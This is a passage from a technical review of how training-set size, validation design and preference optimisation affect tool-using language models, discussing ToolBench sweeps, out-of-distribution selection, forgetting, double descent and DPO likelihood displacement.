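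None of the five splits quite matches G3-Ins. A split that held out combinations of familiar tools would match it most closely. For example, all instructions that combine a video tool with a weather tool would go to validation, while both tools would still appear in other training instructions.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares this approach with ordinary in-distribution validation, using combinations of attributes rather than tools. Selecting by in-distribution validation usually gave the better model, though the selected models still fell 9.26% short of the best available choice on average. However, the validation set of new combinations contained only one combination, which is too little to reliably choose a model that has to handle many.

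Splitting by source dataset can reveal failures that none of the finer splits would. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) fine-tuned models of six sizes on public tool-calling datasets and tested each model on all the datasets. After training on Glaive, their smallest model improved from 42.0% to 44.9% on held-out Glaive examples but fell from 66.0% to 45.5% on another dataset, xLAM.

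The largest model improved by a similar amount on Glaive, from 44.8% to 46.9%, but it also improved on xLAM, from 78.3% to 80.5%. A gain of two or three points on in-distribution validation came with a 20-point loss elsewhere in one case and a small gain in the other, so nobody could have distinguished the two cases using only the Glaive scores.

### Choosing a model when the test differs from the training data

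A size sweep normally ends with choosing one setting, and that choice depends only on how the candidates compare. In-distribution validation can therefore still be useful when the final test is out-of-distribution. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) gives the condition that validation must rank the candidates in roughly the same order as deployment would. If the order is right, a validation score 30 points above the test score does not affect the choice.

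If larger training sets raise accuracy on familiar kinds of request but lower it on new combinations of tools, in-distribution validation will favour the largest set, and a bigger validation set will make that wrong choice more certain. This could be the situation Chen and colleagues face, if they are right about G3-Ins. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites earlier studies in which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were closely correlated, uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

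*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind among tool-use training sets of 979 examples each. A model trained only on multi-turn conversations scored 44.4% on multi-turn tasks, compared with 39.6% for one trained on a mixed set. On tasks that need several tool calls, the model trained on the mixed set scored higher, at 57.1% compared with 54.3%. The better training set therefore depended on the tasks used for validation. The gaps are modest, though, and the paper reports repeated training runs only for its main comparison.

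It seems natural to choose the model on data that differ from the training data, since the final test will differ too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested this idea with image classifiers. Each of their seven datasets has several domains, such as photos, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time for the final test, trained on the others with 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and compared three ways of picking the best:

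- Pooled validation holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on those examples combined. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a separate model for each training domain, leaving that domain out and testing on it. It picks the hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy, then retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population of domains.
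- Oracle selection picks the model on examples from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but it gives an idea of how much room for improvement there is.

These are the test accuracies for ordinary training, in per cent. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Selection method | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six |
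|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 68.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.7 |

The method that simulates the final test did worse than the one that does not account for the shift, but most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is correlated with the label differently in each domain. It has only two training domains, so leaving one out means training on the other alone. *OoD-Bench* (2021) mentions this loss of training data as a reason to avoid the method when there are few domains. On the other six datasets, the gap is under one point.

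In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tried a more careful rule, again with image classifiers. The rule uses pooled validation to narrow 64 hyperparameter settings to 16, then picks the one with the best leave-one-domain-out accuracy after subtracting a penalty for uneven results across domains. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, froze it, and tested it on two others with 14 test domains in total.

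Compared with plain pooled validation, the rule gained 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five test domains and worse on nine. In all 14 cases, the rule had picked a setting that looked more robust across the training domains, but that robustness mostly didn't carry over to the test domains.

Zaveri offers several possible reasons without settling on one. The training domains may not differ from each other in the same way that they differ from the test domain. Penalising uneven results may amplify noise, and each leave-one-out model trains on fewer domains than the final model will. This last problem should be much smaller for ToolBench because it has 49 categories, and leaving one out would remove only about 2% of the data on average.

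Both studies concern hyperparameters for image models, not the size of a training set for a tool-using model, so they don't rule out validation on unfamiliar tools. But they do mean researchers can't assume such validation leads to better choices just because it looks more like the final test. Researchers could reasonably record both in-distribution and out-of-distribution validation scores at every training set size. If the two curves diverge as the training set grows, that is evidence of the effect Chen and colleagues described.

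The out-of-distribution validation set also has to differ from the final test set. *OoD-Bench* includes validation sets that follow neither the training nor the test distribution. With ToolBench, researchers could train on 39 categories, use five others to choose the training-set size, and keep the last five for the final test.

### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a sweep has 16 equally good settings, and each score equals the true value plus independent noise with standard error $s$. If the noise is roughly normal, the highest score will be about $1.8s$ above the true value on average. With 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 50%, $s$ is 5 points, so the top setting would score about 59% in the sweep but about 50% on new tasks. The inflation is about $1.0s$ for the best of four settings and $2.5s$ for the best of 100.

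Testing every setting on the same tasks reduces the inflation somewhat, because an easy set of tasks raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which setting wins. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the expected inflation falls to $1.8s\sqrt{1-r}$, or about $1.2s$ when $r = 0.5$.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias with real models. They used 75 fine-tuning runs on maths and commonsense questions, each with a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They repeatedly split the test questions in half, picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with that run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it but 0.05 points better on the other half (interval −0.22 to +0.34), so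 almost all of the apparent gain came from the selection.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether more validation data help. In 60 of the maths runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points, but that checkpoint was still not reliably better than the final one. In a size sweep, the default comparable to the final checkpoint is training on all the available data. Researchers who claim that a smaller training set is better should compare it with that default on tasks they did not use to choose it.

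### How to run a size sweep

A sound sweep would go roughly as follows:

1. Remove near-duplicates before splitting the data. Laskar and colleagues did this by comparing user queries and tool names, and it removed more than half of Glaive. If researchers split first, copies of one request can end up on both sides even when every instruction stays whole.
2. Set aside the validation and test groups. The groups should be instructions at the very least, and also tools, categories or combinations if the question is about those.
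3. Build nested training sets, so that each smaller set is part of the next larger one. The difference between two sizes then comes from adding examples, not from swapping some for others.
4. Train each size in an equal-epoch version, where larger sets get more updates, and an equal-update version, where smaller sets get more passes. Start each run from the original model with its own learning-rate schedule. A checkpoint taken halfway through a longer run is not a fair substitute, because its learning rate has not yet come down.
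5. Repeat everything with several random seeds, redrawing the nested sets each time. In Zaveri's experiments, the typical standard deviation between seeds was 2.3 points on one dataset and 1.2 on another. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three seeds per size, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of 1.6 points, so even a three-point drop would be uncertain.
6. Extend the range until scores fall on both sides of the best size. If the smallest set does best, as in the TP-LLaMA sweep by instruction, try smaller ones.
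7. Choose the size on the validation set, using a measure fixed in advance, and run the final test once. The measure can change the choice: in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), perplexity, which is a form of loss, tended to pick earlier checkpoints than accuracy did.

The fourth step is the most expensive. With 4.38 samples per instruction and batches of 16, the two versions would look like this.

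| Instructions | Updates in the equal-epoch version (2 epochs) | Epochs in the equal-update version (about 5,480 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,370 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 2,740 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 5,480 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 10,950 | 1 |

If performance falls only in the equal-epoch version, that suggests longer training is the cause. A fall in the equal-update version is harder to interpret because the larger sets also get fewer passes, so the model may do worse because it has seen each example too few times, even if the added examples are good.

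*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind on maths and science problems. The researchers used nested sets of 200 to 51,200 worked solutions and started every run from the base model. After 51,200 updates, one seven-billion-parameter model reached 39% accuracy when trained for 32 epochs on 1,600 solutions, but only 17% when trained for one epoch on 51,200. They had tuned the learning rate for the single epoch on the largest set, which should, if anything, have favoured that setting.

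The number of updates equals samples times epochs divided by batch size, so with a fixed batch size, changing one of samples, epochs or updates always changes at least one of the other two. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore trained on a grid of dataset sizes and epochs, limited only by a maximum number of updates. Researchers can use such a grid to measure the effect of more epochs at each dataset size and of more samples at each number of epochs. For tool use, a grid of four sizes and four epoch counts with three seeds would take 48 training runs, or fewer with a cap on updates.

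## Why more training data can raise error on a different test distribution

More independent examples normally reduce overfitting. A model can memorise the wording of 100 requests much more easily than 100,000, and mistakes in individual examples tend to average out. So overfitting, in the usual sense, is an odd explanation when a larger training set lowers a score, as in the TP-LLaMA experiments.

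People use the word for two different problems:

- In classical overfitting, the model fits noise or the peculiarities of repeated examples, and a clean in-distribution validation set reveals the problem.
- In specialisation, the model learns the training distribution well but loses pretrained behaviour that would have helped elsewhere. In-distribution validation scores keep rising because the validation examples reward the same behaviour as the training examples.

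Fresh examples help prevent classical overfitting, but they don't prevent specialisation and can increase it, because they push the model further towards the training distribution.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose a single number $\theta$ describes how readily a model calls a tool instead of answering directly. Pretraining leaves $\theta$ at 0, the training data favour 1 and the test tasks favour 0.6. After training on $n$ examples,

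$$\theta(n) = \frac{n}{n + 5{,}000}.$$

This is a weighted average in which pretraining counts as 5,000 observations of 0 and each training example as one observation of 1. The squared error is $(\theta - 0.6)^2$ on the test tasks and $(\theta - 1)^2$ in-distribution.

| Training examples | $\theta$ | Test error | In-distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.360 | 1.000 |
| 2,500 | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
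| 7,500 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | 0.004 | 0.111 |
| 40,000 | 0.889 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.160 | 0 |

The test error rises after 7,500 examples because further training moves $\theta$ past the value that minimises it. Noise and repeated examples do not cause the rise, since this setup has neither.

If some other value $c$ is best for the test tasks, the best training-set size is $5{,}000\,c/(1-c)$, which is 45,000 examples for $c = 0.9$ but only about 2,100 for $c = 0.3$. With the same model and data, increasing the training set to 40,000 examples would therefore steadily reduce error on the first test but raise it over most of the range on the second. If $c$ is below 0.5, enough training leaves the model worse than no fine-tuning.

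The numbers 5,000 and 0.6 are only illustrative, and the example simplifies a lot. A real model has billions of parameters and can learn to call tools often in one context and sparingly in another, so it doesn't have to settle on one compromise. Real training data are noisy, which favours larger sets. A larger set may also be more varied, which could bring the training optimum closer to the test optimum. Since $n$ could also stand for gradient updates, the example can't show whether adding examples or training for longer raises the test error.

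### Specialisation in real models

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar curve in a card game. The model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test.

An 11-billion-parameter Llama model learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy kept rising until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its loss on new in-distribution problems continued to fall. Jin and colleagues argue that the decline isn't overfitting and call it "OOD forgetting". *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the same pattern and also reports that the OOD loss ended higher than it began.

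Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on worked reasoning problems. From the checkpoint with the best out-of-distribution score to the end of this fine-tuning, the model's average on maths benchmarks rose from 59.7 to 62.5, but its average on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 51.1. Its score for following explicit instructions fell by 9.2 points, whereas its scores on two tests of advanced knowledge fell by only 1.1 and 1.4. This looks like a loss of habits more than of knowledge, but the pattern isn't consistent, because a smaller Qwen model lost 7.1 points on one of those knowledge tests and gained 3.6 on the other. The drops are also somewhat inflated because they are measured from the best out-of-distribution checkpoint.

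A model can lose part of its advantage on unfamiliar data even while its accuracy there rises. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied this in image classifiers. Across many models, accuracy on a standard test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one quite well. They define effective robustness as

$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}),$$

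where $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}$ are a model's accuracies on the standard and shifted sets, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the general trend predicts.

For one pair of image sets, a fitted trend predicts that a model with 90% accuracy on the standard set will have 79.5% on the shifted set, and that a model with 95% will have 87.8%. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the shifted set minus this prediction. If a model went from 90% to 95% on the standard set and from 82% to 87.8% on the shifted set, it would have improved on both, but its effective robustness would have fallen from 2.5 points to zero. The effective robustness of pretrained models typically rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then mostly disappeared.

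Andreassen and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of effective robustness by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the pretraining task then fell from 69% to 63%, rather than to 39% without those images, but the model retained no more of its effective robustness. Preserving accuracy on an old task therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps whatever helped it with unfamiliar data.

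### Behaviour changes before knowledge

A model can specialise even without a fixed training set to memorise. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial language whose grammar offers several equivalent ways to expand each symbol. They then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions, generating new sequences for every batch.

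The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions, whose share fell from about a half to nearly zero. However, they could still interpret those expansions in context for orders of magnitude more training steps. The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the underlying representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap when they fine-tuned a bilingual model on only one of its languages.

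In their simplified analysis, the first gradient step changes the output in proportion to

$$p_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x),$$

the difference between the probabilities of output $y$ in the fine-tuning and pretraining data. Suppose pretraining uses six expansions equally often and fine-tuning uses three of them. The difference is then $+1/6$ for each expansion that remains and $-1/6$ for each missing one. The model gets pushed away from the missing expansions although no example marks them as wrong.

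The same could happen with tool use. If the recorded trajectories never show a model asking the user for a missing detail, SFT makes the model less likely to ask, even when asking would be best. The model may still recognise when a detail is missing. If so, a prompt or a few new examples might get it to ask again. Luo and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they measured what the models still represented, not how quickly the behaviour returned.

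### Distance from the starting model

Some researchers measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model by comparing its output probabilities with those of the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. It is zero if the two agree and grows large if $\pi$ rarely produces outputs that $\pi_0$ produced often.

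*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%.

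In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 3B was trained to use tools on a dataset called ToolAlpaca. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model kept some earlier abilities while its accuracy on the new task was modest, but those abilities deteriorated quickly as it approached high accuracy. Reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy with much less forgetting.

In a made-up example, two call formats, A and B, both work, and the starting model uses A 80% of the time. The SFT data contain only B. As training reduces the share of A to 50%, 10% and 1%, the divergence from the starting model rises from 0 to 0.19, 1.36 and 3.19, although the model gets no better at the task. Reinforcement learning rewards both formats equally, so it does not push the model away from A.

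Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case with a finite set of outputs, a reward of 0 or 1, a convex family of possible models and some regularity conditions. In that case, policy-gradient training (a common form of reinforcement learning) converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data, meaning outputs that the model produces during training. Reinforcement learning without negative examples preserved earlier abilities about as well as the full method, whereas SimPO, an offline method that uses negative examples, behaved like SFT. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to its starting point.

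*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models, but also shows that the theory depends on its assumptions. SFT minimises the KL divergence in one direction and reinforcement learning in the other. In a toy model that represented the language model as a single bell curve moving to a new task, overlap with the old task fell by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. With separate curves for the old and new tasks, it fell by 0.12 under SFT and almost nothing under reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues consider two curves more realistic for language models, which seems reasonable, but the toy model can't establish that.

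*TMS* (2026) gives a more general guarantee. For any score between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of test prompts can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ over those prompts. This bound is very loose. It allows a change of 0.25 when the divergence is about 0.03 per prompt, and any change at all when the divergence is 0.5 or more. It applies equally to gains and losses, so a large divergence doesn't imply that the score has fallen.

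These studies mostly measure forgetting on general benchmarks, not performance on unfamiliar tools. A model could get worse at common-sense questions and still get better at calling new APIs. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the training settings rather than the number of examples. Their results make it plausible that a longer run on ChatGPT's recorded trajectories would move a model further from its starting point, but not that this would lower its score on G3-Ins.

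Reinforcement learning can reverse some of the loss. In Jin and colleagues' Qwen-2.5-7B experiment, it raised the out-of-distribution average from 51.1 to 54.6, slightly below the earlier peak. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports gains from reinforcement learning after SFT, with the largest on out-of-distribution tasks. But too much SFT can limit the recovery. In the card game, reinforcement learning helped only if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also finds smaller gains from over-trained models, whose output probabilities are overconfident. TP-LLaMA's second stage was DPO on recorded steps, which has its own failure modes, so it may not offer the same recovery.

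### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents familiar inputs without changing how it represents unfamiliar ones. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) calls this feature distortion and compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer (the "head").

Suppose a network computes $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the head and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained features. The correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. After pretraining, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so setting $v = 2$ is enough to make the network correct. However, $x_2$ is always zero in the training data.

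Linear probing sets $v = 2$, which is also correct for $x_2$. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together and ends at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$, whose product is 2. The training error is zero, but $b_2$ has received no gradient, so the network predicts $1.25x_2$ instead of $2x_2$. Stopping early wouldn't help, because $v$ is smaller earlier in training.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general form of this for two-layer linear networks that have more parameters than the data can determine. They assume that the pretrained features are good, that the test data include directions absent from the training data, and that the head starts at random or at zero. In experiments with image classifiers, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head first and then the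 whole network raised the averages to 85.7% and 68.9%.

Later evidence is mixed. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods and finds the reverse, with full fine-tuning scoring highest out-of-distribution (73%) and linear probing lowest (61%).

Even where Kumar and colleagues' theorem holds, it compares two ways of training on the same data and doesn't imply that more data raises error. In the example above, the error on $x_2$ shrinks during fine-tuning, and training examples that vary $x_2$ would remove it. A language model also normally starts fine-tuning with a working output layer, and in the example, fine-tuning would have changed nothing if $v$ had started at 2.

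The error on $x_2$ can grow if the training data contain a new target for $x_1$. Suppose that target is $4x_1$, while the right answer for $x_2$ is still $2x_2$. Full fine-tuning from $v = 2$ then ends at $v \approx 2.40$, so the prediction for $x_2$, which was correct, becomes 20% too high. This is specialisation again, and it happens because familiar and unfamiliar inputs share a parameter.

### Mixed training data

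A training set often combines examples that resemble the test data with others that don't. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding more of the dissimilar examples can first reduce test error and then increase it.

Their simplest case is a classifier that has to place a threshold between two groups of numbers. It trains on $n$ examples from the test distribution and $m$ examples that are shifted by $\Delta$, without knowing which are which. If each group has a variance of 1, the expected squared error of the threshold is

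$$\frac{1}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2.$$

The first term is variance, which falls as the training set grows, and the second is squared bias, which rises with the share of shifted examples. With $n = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.4$, the error is 0.100 without shifted examples, 0.084 with five, 0.090 with ten and 0.140 with 90.

De Silva and colleagues found such curves in image classifiers too, for example when they added strongly rotated pictures to a small set of upright birds and cats. Adding slightly rotated pictures only reduced error, as did adding ImageNet pictures to the CIFAR-10 image set. In one experiment with 100 target images, pretraining didn't prevent the eventual rise in error. Giving shifted examples less weight in the loss did prevent it when the researchers knew which examples were shifted.

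This result doesn't explain the TP-LLaMA sweep very well. The smaller and larger sets were apparently random draws from one pool, so the share of instructions resembling G3-Ins. should have stayed about the same. The bias term would then stay constant while the variance term fell, so more data should have helped. The theory applies better when developers add data from a new source, for example by adding thousands of single-tool requests to a small set of requests that combine tools.

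It could still apply to TP-LLaMA if pretraining acts like the $n$ useful examples, which a growing fine-tuning set gradually outweighs. This is essentially the one-parameter example, with pretraining equivalent to 5,000 examples.

### Double descent

More data can even hurt when the training and test distributions are identical. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considers a linear model with $d$ weights, trained on $n$ noisy samples until it fits them as well as it can. If the true weights have length 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

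$$1 - \frac{n}{d} + \sigma^2 \frac{n}{d-n} \quad (n < d), \qquad \sigma^2 \frac{d}{n-d} \quad (n > d).$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the error is 0.19 at 900 samples, 1.00 at 990, 0.10 at 1,100 and 0.01 at 2,000. Well below 1,000 samples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent finds one with small weights. Close to 1,000, there is little choice of weights left, and fitting the noise requires very large ones. Above 1,000, the model can no longer fit every sample exactly, so the noise starts to average out. Researchers call this double descent because the error falls, rises and falls again.

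In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in neural networks. Translation models of some sizes had a worse test loss after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. The effect appears when the number of samples is close to the maximum that the training procedure can fit with almost no error, and it is strongest with noisy labels. They saw no case in which more data hurt if training stopped at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

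Double descent is an unlikely cause of TP-LLaMA's drop, because two epochs of SFT and one of DPO probably don't bring the training error close to zero. Double descent would also raise the error on in-distribution validation data, and enough additional data would lower that error again.

### How to tell the mechanisms apart in tool use

These mechanisms would leave different signs in a tool-using model.

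| Mechanism | What it might look like | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Classical overfitting | The model repeats calls and arguments memorised from training requests | Loss rises on new in-distribution instructions, and replacing repeated passes with fresh examples removes the problem |
| Specialisation in names and formats | The model favours familiar tool names or one call format, whatever the tool descriptions contain | In-distribution scores keep rising, but renaming the tools or changing the format lowers the score on the same tasks |
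| Specialisation in habits | The model calls a tool when it needs none, or gives up after an error | In-distribution scores keep rising, the mix of calls, answers and abandoned attempts changes, and a prompt or a few examples restores the old behaviour |
| Feature distortion | The model reads descriptions of unfamiliar tools less well | Internal representations change more for familiar tools than for unfamiliar ones, and prompting doesn't help much |
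| Unbalanced mixture | Single-tool requests dominate what the model learns | Changing their weight, with the number of examples and updates fixed, changes the score |
| Double descent | The model can only just fit its training set | Training error is close to zero, in-distribution error peaks too, and a still larger set lowers it |

Several of these causes could occur together, and some produce the same signs. For instance, a model can memorise a tool name from repeated passes over the same data or from thousands of different requests that use the same tool. Only the first would count as classical overfitting.

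Memorised names and fixed formats explain the G3-Ins. result poorly, because the scenario uses familiar tools and the same call format, so memorising them should help. In the one-parameter example, $c$ would be near 1 for such a test, and the best training-set size would be large.

A change in habits fits better, but it isn't obvious why longer training would make the model give up more often. The SFT data come from solved paths that end in an answer, and steps that lead to giving up should appear mainly on the dispreferred side of the DPO pairs. Perhaps the model got worse at changing course after a failed call, because the solved paths leave out most of the search's dead ends. One could test this by counting how often the models trained on the smaller and larger sets repeat a call that has just failed.

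## Why more preference pairs can make a model worse

The larger TP-LLaMA setting used about five times as many preference pairs as the chosen one, so DPO may have caused some or all of the drop. Unlike SFT, DPO doesn't have to make the recorded good step more probable, because its loss depends only on the difference between two outputs.

### How the loss can fall while the good step becomes rarer

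Suppose the preferred and dispreferred steps both start with a log-probability of −10, and $\beta = 0.5$ as in the TP-LLaMA experiments. After some training, the preferred step is at −14 and the dispreferred one at −20. Relative to the reference model they have changed by −4 and −10, so the margin between them is 6. The loss on this pair is now

$$-\log \sigma(0.5 \times 6) = \log(1 + e^{-3}) \approx 0.049,$$

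down from 0.693. By this measure the model has learned the pair almost perfectly, yet the preferred step is only $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, as likely as before.

The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so other outputs must have gained what the two in the pair lost. Those two exact strings started with a combined probability of less than 0.01%, so their loss hardly matters. But the same updates also affect similar strings, so other good calls may become rarer too. The model is no worse if the probability moves to the same call with its arguments in a different order, but it is worse if the probability moves to giving up or to calling a function that is down. The loss doesn't change when this happens, because neither of those outputs is in the pair.

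Accuracy on preference pairs can mislead in the same way. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study this accuracy, meaning how often training raises the preferred output's probability relative to the other's. They point out that both outputs can lose probability while this accuracy improves. They also prove bounds that separate error due to limited data from error that remains when no set of scores fits the preferences, for instance when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. ToolBench's pairs can't form such a cycle at a branching point, because every pair there ranks the successful step above one of its failed siblings. So the theory gives no reason to expect extra pairs to lower TP-LLaMA's accuracy on new pairs, but that accuracy could rise while the model's own calls got worse.

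A fall in the preferred step's probability isn't always a fault. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain that it is to be expected when the reference model has already trained on the preferred outputs. If the reference reproduces their distribution exactly, the average change in their log-probability is

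$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the model's outputs change at all. TP-LLaMA comes close to this case, since its SFT stage trained on successful steps and its DPO stage then preferred steps of the same kind. The preferred steps probably became less likely in the setting that worked, too.

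### Why similar pairs are risky

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred output. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and trace it to outputs sharing parameters. If each output had its own parameter, DPO would raise the probability of the preferred output and lower that of the rejected one.

A language model turns its context into a vector $h$ and scores each possible next token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with a vector $W_z$ for that token. When training on a single pair of one-token outputs adjusts $h$, the score of $z$ changes in proportion to

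$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle.$$

In a made-up example, each vector is a single number for how negative a word is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". A pair that prefers "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $1 - 2 = -1$.

| Change in $h$ | No (preferred) | Never (dispreferred) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| −1 | 65.3% | 4.5% | 30.2% |
| −2 | 22.5% | 0.6% | 76.9% |

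"No" goes from 5 to 39 times as likely as "Never", so the DPO loss keeps falling even as the model's usual answer changes to the opposite.

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes", which is harmless.

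They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs were very similar. The training instead lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

Displacement can happen with a single pair, but earlier experiments had found that larger training sets make it worse, and Razin and colleagues show how. An obvious cause is that the same output is preferred in one pair and dispreferred in another. Pairs that don't contradict each other can also lower a preferred output's probability, because they update the same parameters. This can easily happen in tool use, where fetching a product's details is the right step in one context and a pointless repeat in another.

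### Selecting pairs

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{w},\; \sum_{k} h_{k}^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{w} \Big\|^2,$$

where $h_k^{w}$ and $h_k^{l}$ are the vectors from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred and dispreferred outputs. They trained models on separate sets of 512 pairs with low to high scores. The higher the scores, the further the preferred outputs fell in probability, and with the lowest scores they rose. Counting how many edits separate two outputs didn't predict the effect.

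In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. It also raised the refusal rate more than training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped, as it had with the full set.

So a small part of a preference set can be much better than the whole. But Razin and colleagues left out the pairs whose two responses were most similar, so this is mainly evidence about which pairs to use. TP-LLaMA's smaller and larger sets apparently came from the same pool, so the average similarity within pairs should have been about the same in both. The responses in each pair may also be less alike than two refusals, because the search prompted ChatGPT to try something different at each branching point.

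### Margins without limit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify a different weakness, which appears when one output always wins. Write $\Delta$ for the margin $\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$. Each pair pushes $\Delta$ up with a force of

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

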